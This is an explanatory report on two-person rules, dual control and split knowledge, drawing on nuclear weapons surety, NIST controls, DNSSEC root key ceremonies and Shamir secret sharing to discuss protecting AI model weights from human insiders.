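# Two-Person Rules for Physical Access to High-Value Assets, from Nuclear Weapons to AI Model Weights

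## What is a two-person rule, and what is it for?

A two-person rule requires at least two authorized people for a given act or for entry to a given place. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons, banks apply them to vaults, and the custodians of important cryptographic keys apply them whenever they take a key out of storage. The aim is to stop anyone, whether a thief, a saboteur or someone under stress, from causing a disaster alone. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* requires that no lone individual have unrestricted access to nuclear explosives and other crucial assets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, proposes similar rules for the rooms that hold the most capable AI models.

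Suppose a technician is working alone at night in an AI company's server room, replacing a faulty storage drive that holds a copy of the company's newest model. The technician has a valid badge and a work order. The door log would look the same if the technician also copied the drive, or put it in a bag instead of sending it to the shredder. Security specialists call someone who misuses legitimate access, or is forced to misuse it, an insider. A two-person rule would require a colleague to be in the room. How much that helps depends on what is on the drive and what the colleague is there to do.

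### What is on the drive

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large mathematical functions. Their behavior comes from their weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the function gives useful output. To run a model, a computer turns the input into numbers and combines them with the weights, mostly by multiplication and addition. The surrounding software is much easier to replace, so whoever copies the weights has, for most purposes, the model. The thief avoids the cost of training and can remove the model's safeguards with a little more training. Unlike the owner of stolen gold, the owner of copied weights still has the original and may never notice the theft.

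They are also easy to carry. Take a model with one trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common way of storing them, the weights fill

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1 terabyte in a more compressed format that uses one byte. Either version fits on one drive. Copying 2 terabytes at one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes. Leading developers seldom publish their parameter counts, so the trillion is only an illustration, but the drives holding a model several times larger would still fit in a backpack.

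Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. It protects data at rest on a drive, so a thief who takes an encrypted drive without its key may get nothing of value. It also protects data in transit along a cable or across a network from someone who taps the line. Data in use are harder to protect, because in practice a processor has to work on unencrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues point out that data exist unencrypted in the memory and compute cores of AI accelerators (the specialized chips that train and run models) during computation, and that the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. Vendors therefore do not promise protection against somebody with tools at an open server. Physical access matters most at a running server, where a technician is much closer to readable weights than someone who has only an encrypted drive.

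### Presence and approval

Some two-person rules require two people to be present, while others require two people to agree. Official terms are inconsistent, which makes this difference easy to miss.

The strict form of the two-person rule, also called two-person integrity, requires both people to stay and watch each other. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it *two-person control* and defines it as continuous surveillance of material by at least two authorized people, each familiar with the security requirements and able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task.

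A no-lone zone is an area that no one may occupy alone. Under NIST's *no-lone zone (NLZ)* entry, the area may be empty, but anyone working in it needs at least one other suitably cleared person within sight. This requirement is weaker than two-person integrity because two cleared people who can see each other satisfy it even if neither knows what the other is doing.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from which US agencies choose their safeguards, defines dual authorization as a requirement that two authorized people approve a sensitive command before it runs. The catalogue lists this among controls on access within computer systems and covers physical access separately. The two people need not be in the same building. A manager at home could approve the drive replacement by phone at two in the morning, and the technician would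 then do the work alone, without the manager seeing what happened to the drive.

The same catalogue gives "two-person control" as another name for dual authorization, although the glossary uses that phrase only for continuous surveillance. NIST's *dual authorization* entry adds to the confusion by requiring the "presence and actions" of two people. A company that reports having dual authorization might therefore mean two people in a room or two approvals in software, and an auditor has to ask which.

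In its discussion of the control in the catalogue, NIST gives two cautions. The first is about collusion, meaning willing cooperation between insiders to defeat a control. NIST suggests that organizations consider rotating the duty so that the same two people do not always approve each other's requests. The second is about emergencies, when waiting for a second approval could endanger the public or the environment. For cases such as a threat to human life, the catalogue also describes an override that leaves an audit record. Somebody has to read that record afterwards, because the override can also be used to get around the rule.

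### Dual control and split knowledge

Under dual control, two people each hold something, such as a key, a code or a card, and nobody can reach the asset without both. A safe with two locks and two keyholders is the simplest example. The PCI Security Standards Council, the payment-card industry's standards body, defines *dual control* slightly more broadly, as two or more entities, usually people, acting together so that no single person can access or use the protected material.

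Under NIST's *split knowledge* entry, a secret is divided among separate people or teams so that none of them knows the whole. People confuse split knowledge with dual control partly because the two often occur together. For example, the PCI Security Standards Council requires split knowledge of a key as part of dual control whenever people generate, carry or load that key by hand. But dual control can exist without split knowledge. If two keyholders must act together to open a safe that holds a complete, readable password, either of them can memorize the password and later use it alone to get the data.

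Cutting a code in half is a weak way to split it between two people. If each person holds six digits of a twelve-digit code, either one has to guess only the other six, which leaves a million possibilities instead of the trillion an outsider faces. A better method splits each digit separately, using a new random digit each time. If a digit of the code is 7, for example, a machine might draw a random 4 for the first person and give the second person the difference, 3. Adding the two shares and dropping any tens restores the 7. The person holding the 3 learns nothing about the original digit, because every digit from 0 to 9 is still equally likely.

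More elaborate schemes divide a key into *n* shares, any *k* of which can rebuild it. Under NIST's definition, someone with *k* − 1 shares learns nothing about the key except possibly its length. The quorum, *k*, is the smallest number of keyholders who must act together. With a quorum of three out of five, two dishonest holders cannot rebuild the key, and the organization can lose two shares without losing the key.

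For an AI company, split knowledge suits the keys that encrypt the weights better than the weights themselves. The weights must be readable while the model runs, so once a quorum has unlocked them for a server, split knowledge no longer protects the copy in that server's memory.

How an organization enforces these rules also matters. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history of the practice from Sandia National Laboratories, distinguishes engineered measures, such as a vault with two locks, from human ones, which depend mainly on people following a procedure. A second lock works equally well at any hour, but a sign forbidding lone entry works only if the staff on duty obey it.

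### A peer or an escort

The second person may be a peer who understands the work or an escort who only accompanies the person doing it. US nuclear rules require a peer. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014) requires at least two authorized people at any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task and must understand the applicable safety and security requirements.

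In July 2025 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud computing systems, under the supervision of US "digital escorts" with security clearances. The engineers sent commands, and the escorts entered them into the government's systems. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. One contractor advertised the escort job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, with a clearance required and technical skills "highly preferred".

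Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, told ProPublica that an escort would have no idea if a script with a name like "fix_servers" was malicious. By his account, the arrangement provided a recording and a witness but did not stop a foreign developer from doing harm. Microsoft replied that escorts received specific training and that it also had an internal review process for requests. It is not known whether any engineer ever abused the arrangement. The escorts worked over a video link, so the case does not directly test a two-person rule for a room, but they would not have understood the scripts any better by being in the same room as the developer.

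The Pentagon's response addressed the same weakness. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025), the department now requires escorts to be technically qualified in the system they are giving access to. Vendors must also keep logs that identify the escort and the person escorted and record the commands. A similar problem arises with physical access to a data center, where a security guard can see someone pocket a drive but probably cannot tell whether a technician has connected the right cable or loaded the right firmware onto a server.

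### What the second person can do

A second person can block an act, notice it, deter it or catch an honest mistake. Blocking usually requires a mechanism, such as a lock that needs a key from each person or software that waits for a second approval. A colleague standing nearby is poorly placed to stop anything by force, and few employers would want them to try. But the colleague can notice someone taking a drive and raise the alarm before it leaves the building. Noticing requires attention and, when the act is less obvious than pocketing a drive, knowledge of the work.

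A two-person rule can also deter theft, because an employee who expects a colleague to report a theft may never attempt one. This could be the rule's largest benefit, but it is hard to measure because a theft that nobody attempts leaves no trace. Deterrence also has little effect on someone who does not expect to face the consequences, such as a spy who plans to leave the country that evening.

Mistakes get less attention than theft but are part of the same problem. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), which covers a revised guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, includes negligence and unintentional actions among insider threats, alongside malicious conduct. The technician in the server room might pull the wrong drive, or send one for resale without wiping it. A teammate who knows the system well is the best person to catch that. A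 relative stranger from another team may be better at catching a thief, since friends make excuses for each other. Rotating the pairs, as NIST suggests to guard against collusion, brings in strangers but may reduce the familiarity that helps catch mistakes.

### How the rule fails

A criminal can defeat the rule by putting both people under duress, which means forcing them to act through threats or violence. Someone who can threaten one keyholder can often threaten two. Pedersen begins with two robberies of this kind, at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983 and the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004.

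Two-person rules assume that two people will rarely collude willingly. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* guideline states that malicious collusion between two or more authorized people is much less likely than misconduct by one person acting alone. This is plausible when a roster pairs two colleagues, but less so when one of them chose the other or when a foreign intelligence service has spent years placing both.

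Inattention is a more ordinary failure. The second person looks at a phone, steps out for coffee, or stops watching after many uneventful drive replacements. The log still lists both people, so the organization continues to believe that it has a working control.

The last way a two-person rule can fail is that someone reaches the asset without entering the room. Model weights also cross networks, sit in backups and run in other buildings, so a hacker can reach them remotely without passing the two people at the door. A thief got around a similar safeguard in 1855, when a British railway company was carrying gold in safes with two locks each. The company kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone so that nobody could open the safes on the train between them. According to Pedersen, an insider supplied a wax impression of one key, and the thief took an impression of the other, which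 a railway employee kept in an unlocked cupboard. The thief then had copies of both keys and could remove the gold without either keyholder opening a lock.

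## How is access to nuclear weapons kept in pairs?

The US Air Force, which keeps the country's land-based nuclear missiles and the weapons for its bombers, calls its two-person rule the two-person concept. Older accounts usually cite instruction AFI 91-104, but the Air Force replaced it in March 2020. The rule is now in chapter 5 of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), amended in 2022. ("Surety" is the military's word for safety, security and control combined.) Spangdahlem Air Base's *Nuclear Surety Standards* (2026), which covers a US base in Germany and its outlying units, still requires compliance with that chapter.

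Worry about lone access dates from when the United States was spreading its nuclear weapons across many bases. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who toured NATO bases with a congressional delegation in 1960, later recalled seeing aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs on a German runway, guarded by one young American private. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, now called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. The Air Force had its own two-person requirements in regulation AFR 122-4, which became AFI 91-104 in the 1990s.

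The rule's stated aim has softened a little. The first version of the U.S. Air Force's *AFI 91-104* was meant to ensure that a lone person could not perform an incorrect or unauthorized act on a weapon. The current chapter describes measures to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act, although its glossary keeps the stronger language.

### Who counts as a pair

Before two people can serve as a pair, a commander must authorize both, and a supervisor must verify that each holds a reliability certification, has finished surety training, knows the surety requirements of the task and can promptly detect an incorrect or unauthorized act. Each must also be assigned to that particular task. The training, which everyone repeats every 15 months, includes a closed-book test of at least 20 questions with a pass mark of 80 percent. Anyone who fails needs remedial training and must pass a different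 test before doing nuclear work.

The Air Force does not allow two people with only interim certification to form a pair. A guard who controls the entrance also cannot serve as the partner of someone inside.

The Air Force also excludes some people because of what they know. Nobody with the Energy Department's "Sigma 14" access, which covers ways of defeating a weapon's safeguards against unauthorized detonation, may join a pair that could reach a weapon. Such an expert might be the best person to spot subtle sabotage, but would also be the most capable of committing it.

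Someone who does not qualify, such as an outside repair specialist, may enter for a specific task if a qualified pair escorts them, which makes the smallest permitted party three. The escorts must be able to detect incorrect acts. The digital escorts in Microsoft's government cloud could not have met this requirement, according to one of them.

### Inside a no-lone zone

The Air Force designates a no-lone zone wherever there is a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component, which is a part that someone could tamper with to help arm, launch or retarget a weapon. Units mark the zone clearly at its internal entry point but may not put signs on the outside, because those would help an intruder choose a building.

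Everyone gets a briefing before entering the zone. A work party's briefing covers the job, the limits of the zone, the location of weapons and critical components, emergency procedures and the two-person concept. The briefing for visitors focuses on safety precautions, escorts and emergency procedures.

Once work starts, the pair must follow the two-person rule until other authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon or component, even if their shift ends first.

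To secure a critical component in a vault, the unit fits every entrance with two padlocks that no one person can open, or with a lock that takes two separate combinations. Motion and door detectors must cover every opening larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a sheet of letter paper, and report to a remote post staffed at all hours. Alternatively, the unit can protect the component itself with tamper-detecting seals developed by the National Security Agency. Only a qualified pair may install or verify seals, and the people who look after the stock of seals may not install them. Otherwise someone could open a container and fit a fresh seal.

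The Air Force treats a lapse in mutual observation as a violation only if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, which it defines as having the necessary time and physical proximity. In a party of three or more, one person may use a toilet inside the zone unobserved if the compartment gives no access to anything that needs protection. One partner may also go briefly out of sight when constant observation would be unsafe or impossible. The same test would be much stricter in a server room, because plugging in a small device takes only a few seconds.

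Locks and seals can sometimes take the place of a second watcher. During some maintenance at a launch control center, after the team has removed every critical component, one qualified person may watch a door alone. Two combination locks secure the door. In one version of the procedure, the watcher knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also puts a numbered seal on the door and checks the number with someone off site when attaching and breaking it. Nobody may keep unused seals at the site.

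### What happens after a lapse

A person who sees a partner start an unauthorized act must immediately try to stop it, then report it. If someone was alone in the zone with the opportunity to cause damage, that is a violation and must be reported even if there is no sign of damage.

Whenever two-person control of a critical component lapses, technicians must repeat its operational certification, which verifies that the part works as designed and that no credible threat remains. If a unit stores a component improperly, the component loses its certification unless investigators can positively rule out tampering. A broken seal also triggers an investigation, and the unit keeps control of the system until it resolves the matter.

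This kind of recovery is not possible with model weights, because inspecting them does not reveal whether somebody copied them. After a lapse, an AI company could study its logs and search the technician, but it would have no equivalent of a retest and would have to decide whether to assume a theft.

The Air Force lets personnel depart from the two-person concept in a real emergency, such as an immediate threat to people's safety or a weapon's security, but a war exercise does not count as one.

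### Launching a Minuteman missile

The Minuteman III, the American land-based nuclear missile, sits in an unmanned silo miles from the underground launch control center where its crew works. Five centers oversee a squadron of 50 missiles. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require two certified officers on duty in each center, one of them the crew commander.

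A launch would begin with a coded message. The two officers decode it and open a steel safe with two locks. Each officer knows the combination to only one lock. The safe holds sealed authenticators, and the officers compare the codes in them with the message to check that the order is genuine. Both officers must authenticate the order before the crew may send any command to enable or launch a missile.

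The Department of Defense also describes a "positive enable system" that requires specific coded inputs before an intercontinental missile can launch. These codes come with the launch order, so two officers who tried to launch without one would lack them even with the safe open.

The crew then has to operate launch controls that one person cannot work alone. *Two-man rule*, by the nuclear historian Wellerstein (2018), describes launch keys set too far apart for one person to reach both quickly. It cites the Titan II, an earlier missile that would launch only if two people turned their keys at the same moment. Because of the distance between the switches, even an officer willing to break the rule cannot turn both keys alone.

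Turning both keys in a launch center casts only one vote, and a launch normally requires a second vote from another center. A single vote can still cause a launch after a timer runs out, because an attack might leave only one crew alive to carry out a genuine order. The Air Force requires the timer to run for at least 30 minutes so that other crews can notice the command and inhibit it, which they must begin doing immediately if it is unauthorized. In peacetime, two rogue officers with the right codes would therefore need either a second rogue crew or at least 30 minutes in which no other crew reacted.

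This protection depends on other crews being able to watch, so at least two centers must normally be able to monitor and inhibit every silo in the squadron. If only one can, its launch panel may hold only the code that inhibits a launch, and outside periods of high alert the crew must erase its launch codes. Alternatively, technicians lock the affected missiles in a safe position by hand. If commanders bring launch-capable panels to a lone center during a crisis, they must staff it with two full crews. Both crews then authenticate any order, and at least two of the four officers stay awake.

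In ordinary conditions, the Air Force lets one of the two officers in a center sleep, because locks and seals take the place of that officer's attention. Both must be awake when someone has unlocked the authenticator container or inserted code values, when the integrity of the seals is in doubt, or when the blast door is neither pinned nor latched. They must also both be awake if anyone else is in the center, with a narrow exception for certain senior commanders.

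### Custody and control over use

Most people who work near nuclear weapons guard, move, inspect or repair them and have no part in launching them. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for Long Term Storage and Maintenance Operations for Nuclear Weapons* (2024) defines custody as responsibility for the control, transfer and movement of weapons and for access to them. Use control is separate and covers the measures that permit authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use.

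In an emergency, such as a fire in a storage building, a commander may set aside the two-person requirement to save lives or a weapon, but no emergency allows anyone to fire a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

During repairs at a silo, the Air Force adds other safeguards to the two-person rule. Soon after entering, the team puts a safety switch in its safe position and removes the key. Before most work on the guidance or propulsion systems, technicians remove the part of the missile that carries the warhead. For simulated launches with real equipment, two people who did not prepare the site physically check that the team has disconnected the ignition cable and pinned the arming devices. This second pair can catch something that both members of the original team did wrong, whether by accident or on purpose.

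Code handling rules go further than requiring a pair, because no individual, courier team or installation team may have access to a combination of codes and devices that would reveal everything needed to enable or launch a weapon. The Air Force calls the corresponding hardware procedure "split handling". Its stated purpose is to deny the whole launch function even to a qualified pair, so these controls account for the possibility that both members are dishonest.

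AI companies cannot separate custody from use as fully as nuclear forces can. A thief who steals a bomb with a permissive action link still has to get past the link, whereas one who steals readable model weights can run them on any suitable computers, and the original owner cannot lock them. Security therefore depends more on physical custody for weights than for warheads.

The surety standards in the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) now include preventing unauthorized access to nuclear weapons by digital as well as physical means.

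### Vetting both members

A two-person rule depends on both people being reliable. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out how commanders choose people for nuclear duty and keep checking on them. The department has used the broader name "Personnel Reliability Assurance" for the policy since 2016, and both names appear in current manuals.

According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025), candidates for the program must be dependable, alert, technically proficient and able to adjust to emergencies. They also need emotional stability, integrity, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. The last criterion gives a commander grounds to turn away someone who is competent and loyal but uneasy about the work.

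People remain under review after they are certified. A certifying official must observe them frequently, and they agree to let officials and doctors review records such as medical, police and employment files and credit reports. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) also requires certified military personnel to take a drug test every calendar year. Participants must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. If stress or a new prescription might impair someone, the official can suspend that person from nuclear duties without starting to revoke their certification. This probably makes honest reporting easier, since a temporary problem need not end someone's career.

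Vetting and pairing reinforce each other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 1,000 people with access would misuse it. If chance alone decides who works together, the probability that both members of a pair would do so is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

If better vetting halved the rate of bad insiders to one in 2,000, it would halve the risk from a person working alone and cut the risk of two bad partners to a quarter, or one in four million. Pairing also limits the damage from people vetting misses and gives each participant a colleague who may notice a change in behavior.

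The multiplication is valid only if the two people are independent, and they are not if one recruits the other or if both have the same weakness that screening missed. The Department of Defense therefore layers its safeguards and acknowledges that they give no absolute assurance. They had already failed in August 2007, when a B-52 carried nuclear-armed missiles on an unauthorized flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

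### Plutonium and enriched uranium

A guard can count warheads, but plutonium and highly enriched uranium often exist as powders, solutions and scrap, from which a worker might take a little at a time. The rules for these materials therefore place more emphasis on what leaves the room.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, applies its strictest physical protection to a "formula quantity" of material. The threshold is 5,000 grams, calculated by adding the grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium to 2.5 times the combined grams of plutonium and uranium-233. Two kilograms of plutonium are enough to reach it.

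At sites above the threshold, the NRC requires licensees to keep people under observation in the areas that hold the material, but gives them some choice of method. A team of at least two people, none with authorized access to the area, must search all vehicles, packages, tools and waste leaving it. People leaving generally go through two separate searches. When a site prepares material for shipment, at least two people must watch the packing and verify the contents, weight and seals.

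The Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories and plants, forbids anyone from having unrestricted access to nuclear explosives alone. Like the military program, it combines pairing with vetting. Its Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear explosives or with the largest and most attractive quantities of weapons-usable material, and they must be recertified each year through a process that includes medical and management reviews.

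The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that advises governments on nuclear security, is less strict. For the most sensitive material, it recommends constant surveillance whenever people are in the inner area, and gives the two-person rule as an example of how to do this. Each government decides how to put the recommendation into its own regulations.

Of these measures, the NRC's exit searches are the closest to what an AI company would need for storage drives. However, searchers can find plutonium with radiation detectors, while a drive full of model weights looks the same as an empty one.

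## How do key ceremonies divide control of a cryptographic key?

A cryptographic key is a number, so anyone who can read it can copy it without removing the original. The custodians of very important keys therefore use them only at ceremonies, which are scripted meetings where several people must each contribute something before the key will work. The best-documented ceremony protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use.

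DNSSEC, an extension of the Domain Name System, adds digital signatures to the system's answers so that software can check that nobody has altered them. The chain of signatures starts at the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .jp. A single root key signs a second key, which the company Verisign holds and uses to sign the list. Someone with a secret copy of the root key and the ability to intercept internet traffic could forge answers and send people to false sites.

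The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), run by an affiliate of the nonprofit ICANN, keeps the root key at El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. *Root KSK Management in 2020*, a set of slides by the head of IANA (Davies, 2020), explains that the design guards mainly against undetected access, because IANA can replace a key if it knows that someone has accessed it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) covers replacing the key after either compromise or loss, but an AI company cannot make stolen weights useless by replacing them.

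### Who has to take part

IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven trusted people to reach the key and activate it.

| Role | What the person contributes | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Entry to the safe room with a witness; a second key to every deposit box | 1 |
| Internal witness | Entry to the safe room with the administrator | 1 |
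| Controller of the equipment safe | The combination to that safe | 1 of 2 |
| Controller of the credentials safe | The combination to that safe | 1 of 2 |
| Crypto officer | The key to one deposit box | 3 of 7 |

The administrator carries out most steps, while the internal witness checks them against the script and records any deviation. The crypto officers are volunteers from the technical community who are unaffiliated with ICANN or Verisign. No one may hold two trusted roles.

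IANA designed these combinations so that the chance of finding a colluding group is below one in a million, assuming that 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest. The claim is easy to check if each of the four staff roles has two holders at a site. The chance that at least one of two holders is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. The chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.0038. Multiplying these gives

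0.0975⁴ × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000034, or about one in three million.

The officers alone would reduce the chance only to about one in 270, so the staff roles account for most of the calculated protection. But this calculation depends on the assumption that everyone acts independently, which is least convincing for staff who share an employer and know each other.

### Two safes inside a cage

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes seven nested tiers of protection. The first three lead to the ceremony room, which is the fourth. The fifth is the safe room, a cage reachable only from the ceremony room. Each room requires two authorized people whenever anyone is inside. So when the administrator and a witness enter the safe room, another pair has to stay in the ceremony room, which is one reason a signing needs at least nine people in practice.

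Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025), the doors stay locked if the power fails. Security staff must treat any entry without advance authorization, or any loss of contact with the monitoring system, as an intrusion.

The two safes are the sixth tier. One holds the hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store the key and sign with it without revealing it. The other holds the crypto officers' deposit boxes. No one may be a controller for both safes, and every controller needs an escort to reach either one. Opening a deposit box requires both the officer's key and the administrator's.

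Each box contains a smartcard or similar credential in a tamper-evident bag. The officers take home the keys to their boxes, while the cards stay on IANA's premises. Any three of the seven cards can activate a module. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN for every smartcard to 11223344. Because this PIN is public, the protection depends on who can get to the cards.

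### Working through the script

At a signing ceremony, the administrator follows a published script that lists every step. After the controllers open the safes, the participants bring a module and the officers' cards into the ceremony room. They insert three cards, one at a time, and at least three officers must stay while the module is active.

The administrator then loads Verisign's request from a portable drive. The module cannot verify that a request is genuine, so the participants have to check it before they sign. One method uses a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A Verisign representative whom the participants know reads the hash aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker, and the participants compare it with the hash of the loaded file. Alternatively, the signing software can verify that the request follows from the previous one.

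Once the module has signed the request, the administrator copies the result to a portable drive and deactivates the module. Everything goes into new sealed bags, which participants sign, and then back into the safes before anyone leaves. The bags carry serial numbers, so someone who opened one between ceremonies could not simply replace it with another.

A normal ceremony produces nine sets of signatures to cover about three months. Each set is valid for 21 days, which limits how long a fraudulent one would be useful.

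IANA streams its key ceremonies and publishes the records. For a ceremony in August 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides footage from three audit cameras, the annotated script, the logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system. Outsiders can therefore look for mistakes that everyone in the room missed. An AI company would find it harder to be this open, because footage of its server room might help an intruder, but an outside auditor could do some of the same checking.

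### Two emergencies in 2020

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, one safe would not open during an upgrade to the safe locks. The lock indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt did not move. A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into the safe and triggered some of the lock's defenses. Davies and colleagues had to consider whether the crypto officers would need to fly home before the safe was open.

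IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) gives the ceremony's start as 5 p.m. on 15 February, three days late. The delay did little harm because the signatures were not needed until April. The incident showed that a locksmith with enough time could get past a safe controller. Witnesses, records and the difficulty of drilling a safe unnoticed protected against a dishonest locksmith.

The pandemic caused a harder problem two months later. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the outside volunteers are deliberately spread around the world to reduce risk. According to the trade publication Domain Incite, those for El Segundo lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States. Davies called this dispersal "your worst enemy" in recovering from a threat such as a pandemic.

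One option was to drill open the officers' deposit boxes. On a public mailing list, Myasoedov objected that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. IANA instead asked four officers to mail their box keys in tamper-evident bags, each to a different employee. It moved the April ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo and allowed only its own and ICANN's staff into the room. The officers watched on a private video call and could interrupt.

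They also signed nine months of key material instead of three, so that nobody would have to travel again before February 2021. IANA stored the later signatures and released them every three months.

The officers had agreed to the plan, but after mailing their keys they could no longer stop the ceremony by withholding them. That day, employees of closely connected organizations held everything needed to use the root key. Face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022, according to a presentation published by NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group.

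### Replacing the root key

IANA had replaced the root key only once before 2026. Davies reported in *Root KSK Updates* that IANA postponed that change from 2017 to October 2018 to investigate unexpected measurements, and then proposed replacing the key every three years. The pandemic delayed the next replacement. IANA generated a new key in 2023, abandoned it because the hardware modules were reaching the end of their life, and generated another in April 2024.

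The new key started signing on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change was complete and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, the Japanese domain registry. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, and its *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the key's deletion for April 2027.

Participants in the August ceremony had also signed versions that would have postponed or reversed the change in case it went wrong. Almost 30 months passed between the new key's creation and its first use, mostly because computers around the world had to be updated to trust it. An emergency replacement would have to be much faster and would probably cause more disruption.

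### Splitting a secret with a straight line

The crypto officers' cards unlock a device that already contains the root key. In case every device fails, IANA keeps protected backups, and seven other volunteers hold shares of a key needed to restore the backups. Any five of these volunteers can rebuild that key. IANA requires a "threshold secret sharing scheme" for this but does not specify which one. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known scheme in 1979.

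Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point does not. Suppose the secret is 11 and any two people should be able to recover it. A computer chooses a random slope, in this case 5, and uses the line

f(x) = 11 + 5x.

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing by 17 and keeping only the remainder, so every result is between 0 and 16. The first two shares are

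f(1) = 11 + 5 = 16

f(2) = 11 + 10 = 21, which leaves 4 modulo 17.

One person receives the point (1, 16) and the other receives (2, 4). To recover the secret, they first calculate the slope, which is 4 − 16 = −12, or 5 modulo 17. They then subtract 5 from 16 to get from x = 1 back to x = 0, where the value is the secret, 11.

Neither person can work out the secret alone. The holder of (1, 16) knows that the secret plus the slope equals 16, but the secret could be 3 with a slope of 13, or 12 with a slope of 4. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. The same is true for the holder of (2, 4), for whom a secret of 3 would fit a slope of 9.

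The computer can make more shares from the same line, such as f(3) = 9, and any two will recover the secret. For a quorum of five, it uses a curve with four random coefficients and powers up to x⁴. Five points determine the curve, but every secret is still possible if someone has only four. A real system replaces 17 with an enormous prime number, since an attacker could easily try all 17 possible secrets.

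### Unlocking a device or rebuilding a secret

If five people combine their shares on an ordinary laptop, the complete secret is then in the laptop's memory. Anyone who controls the laptop can copy the secret and use it later without the five people.

A quorum of cards avoids the need to rebuild the key. Three officers can authorize a signing session while the root key stays inside the module, and the next session needs three officers again. But everyone has to trust the module to enforce the rule. With Shamir's scheme, by contrast, someone with too few shares cannot recover the secret, regardless of the hardware's quality. IANA reduces the danger of rebuilding a key by never allowing one person or organization to hold the complete backup key.

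An AI company could use a quorum of cards to guard the encryption key for an archive of model weights. This method would not protect weights in use, because a hardware security module can sign a small file internally but cannot run a large model.

### Military keys and the Walker spy ring

The US government requires two-person integrity for storing and handling Top Secret keying material, which includes the keys that military units load into their encryption equipment. A typical container has two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. Once the container is open, both people can read the whole key, so each must make sure the other does not copy it.

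The John Walker spy case may have prompted this rule, but the link is uncertain. Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. He photographed lists of keys, so nothing went missing. After he retired from the Navy in 1976, he relied on Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman with similar access. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, and the Defense Department then set up a commission to review its security practices.

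The case exposed the danger of letting one person have access to keys alone, and it probably led to stricter use of pairs. Nuclear forces had been using two-person rules long before 1985, so the idea did not come from this case. The timing also doesn't show whether the Navy had no such rule for Top Secret keys or already had one that people ignored.

Two-person integrity, if followed, would have made the spy ring's work harder. Walker and Whitworth supplied keys mainly one after the other, so each would have had to recruit a colleague on the spot or wait for one to look away.

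### Choosing a quorum

Requiring more keyholders to act together makes collusion less likely to succeed but raises the chance that too few will be available. The rough probabilities below are for seven keyholders who act independently. Each has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest, as IANA assumes, and a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when needed, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Quorum | Enough dishonest holders to misuse the key | Too few available holders to use it |
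|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 of 7 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 39 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 in 2 |

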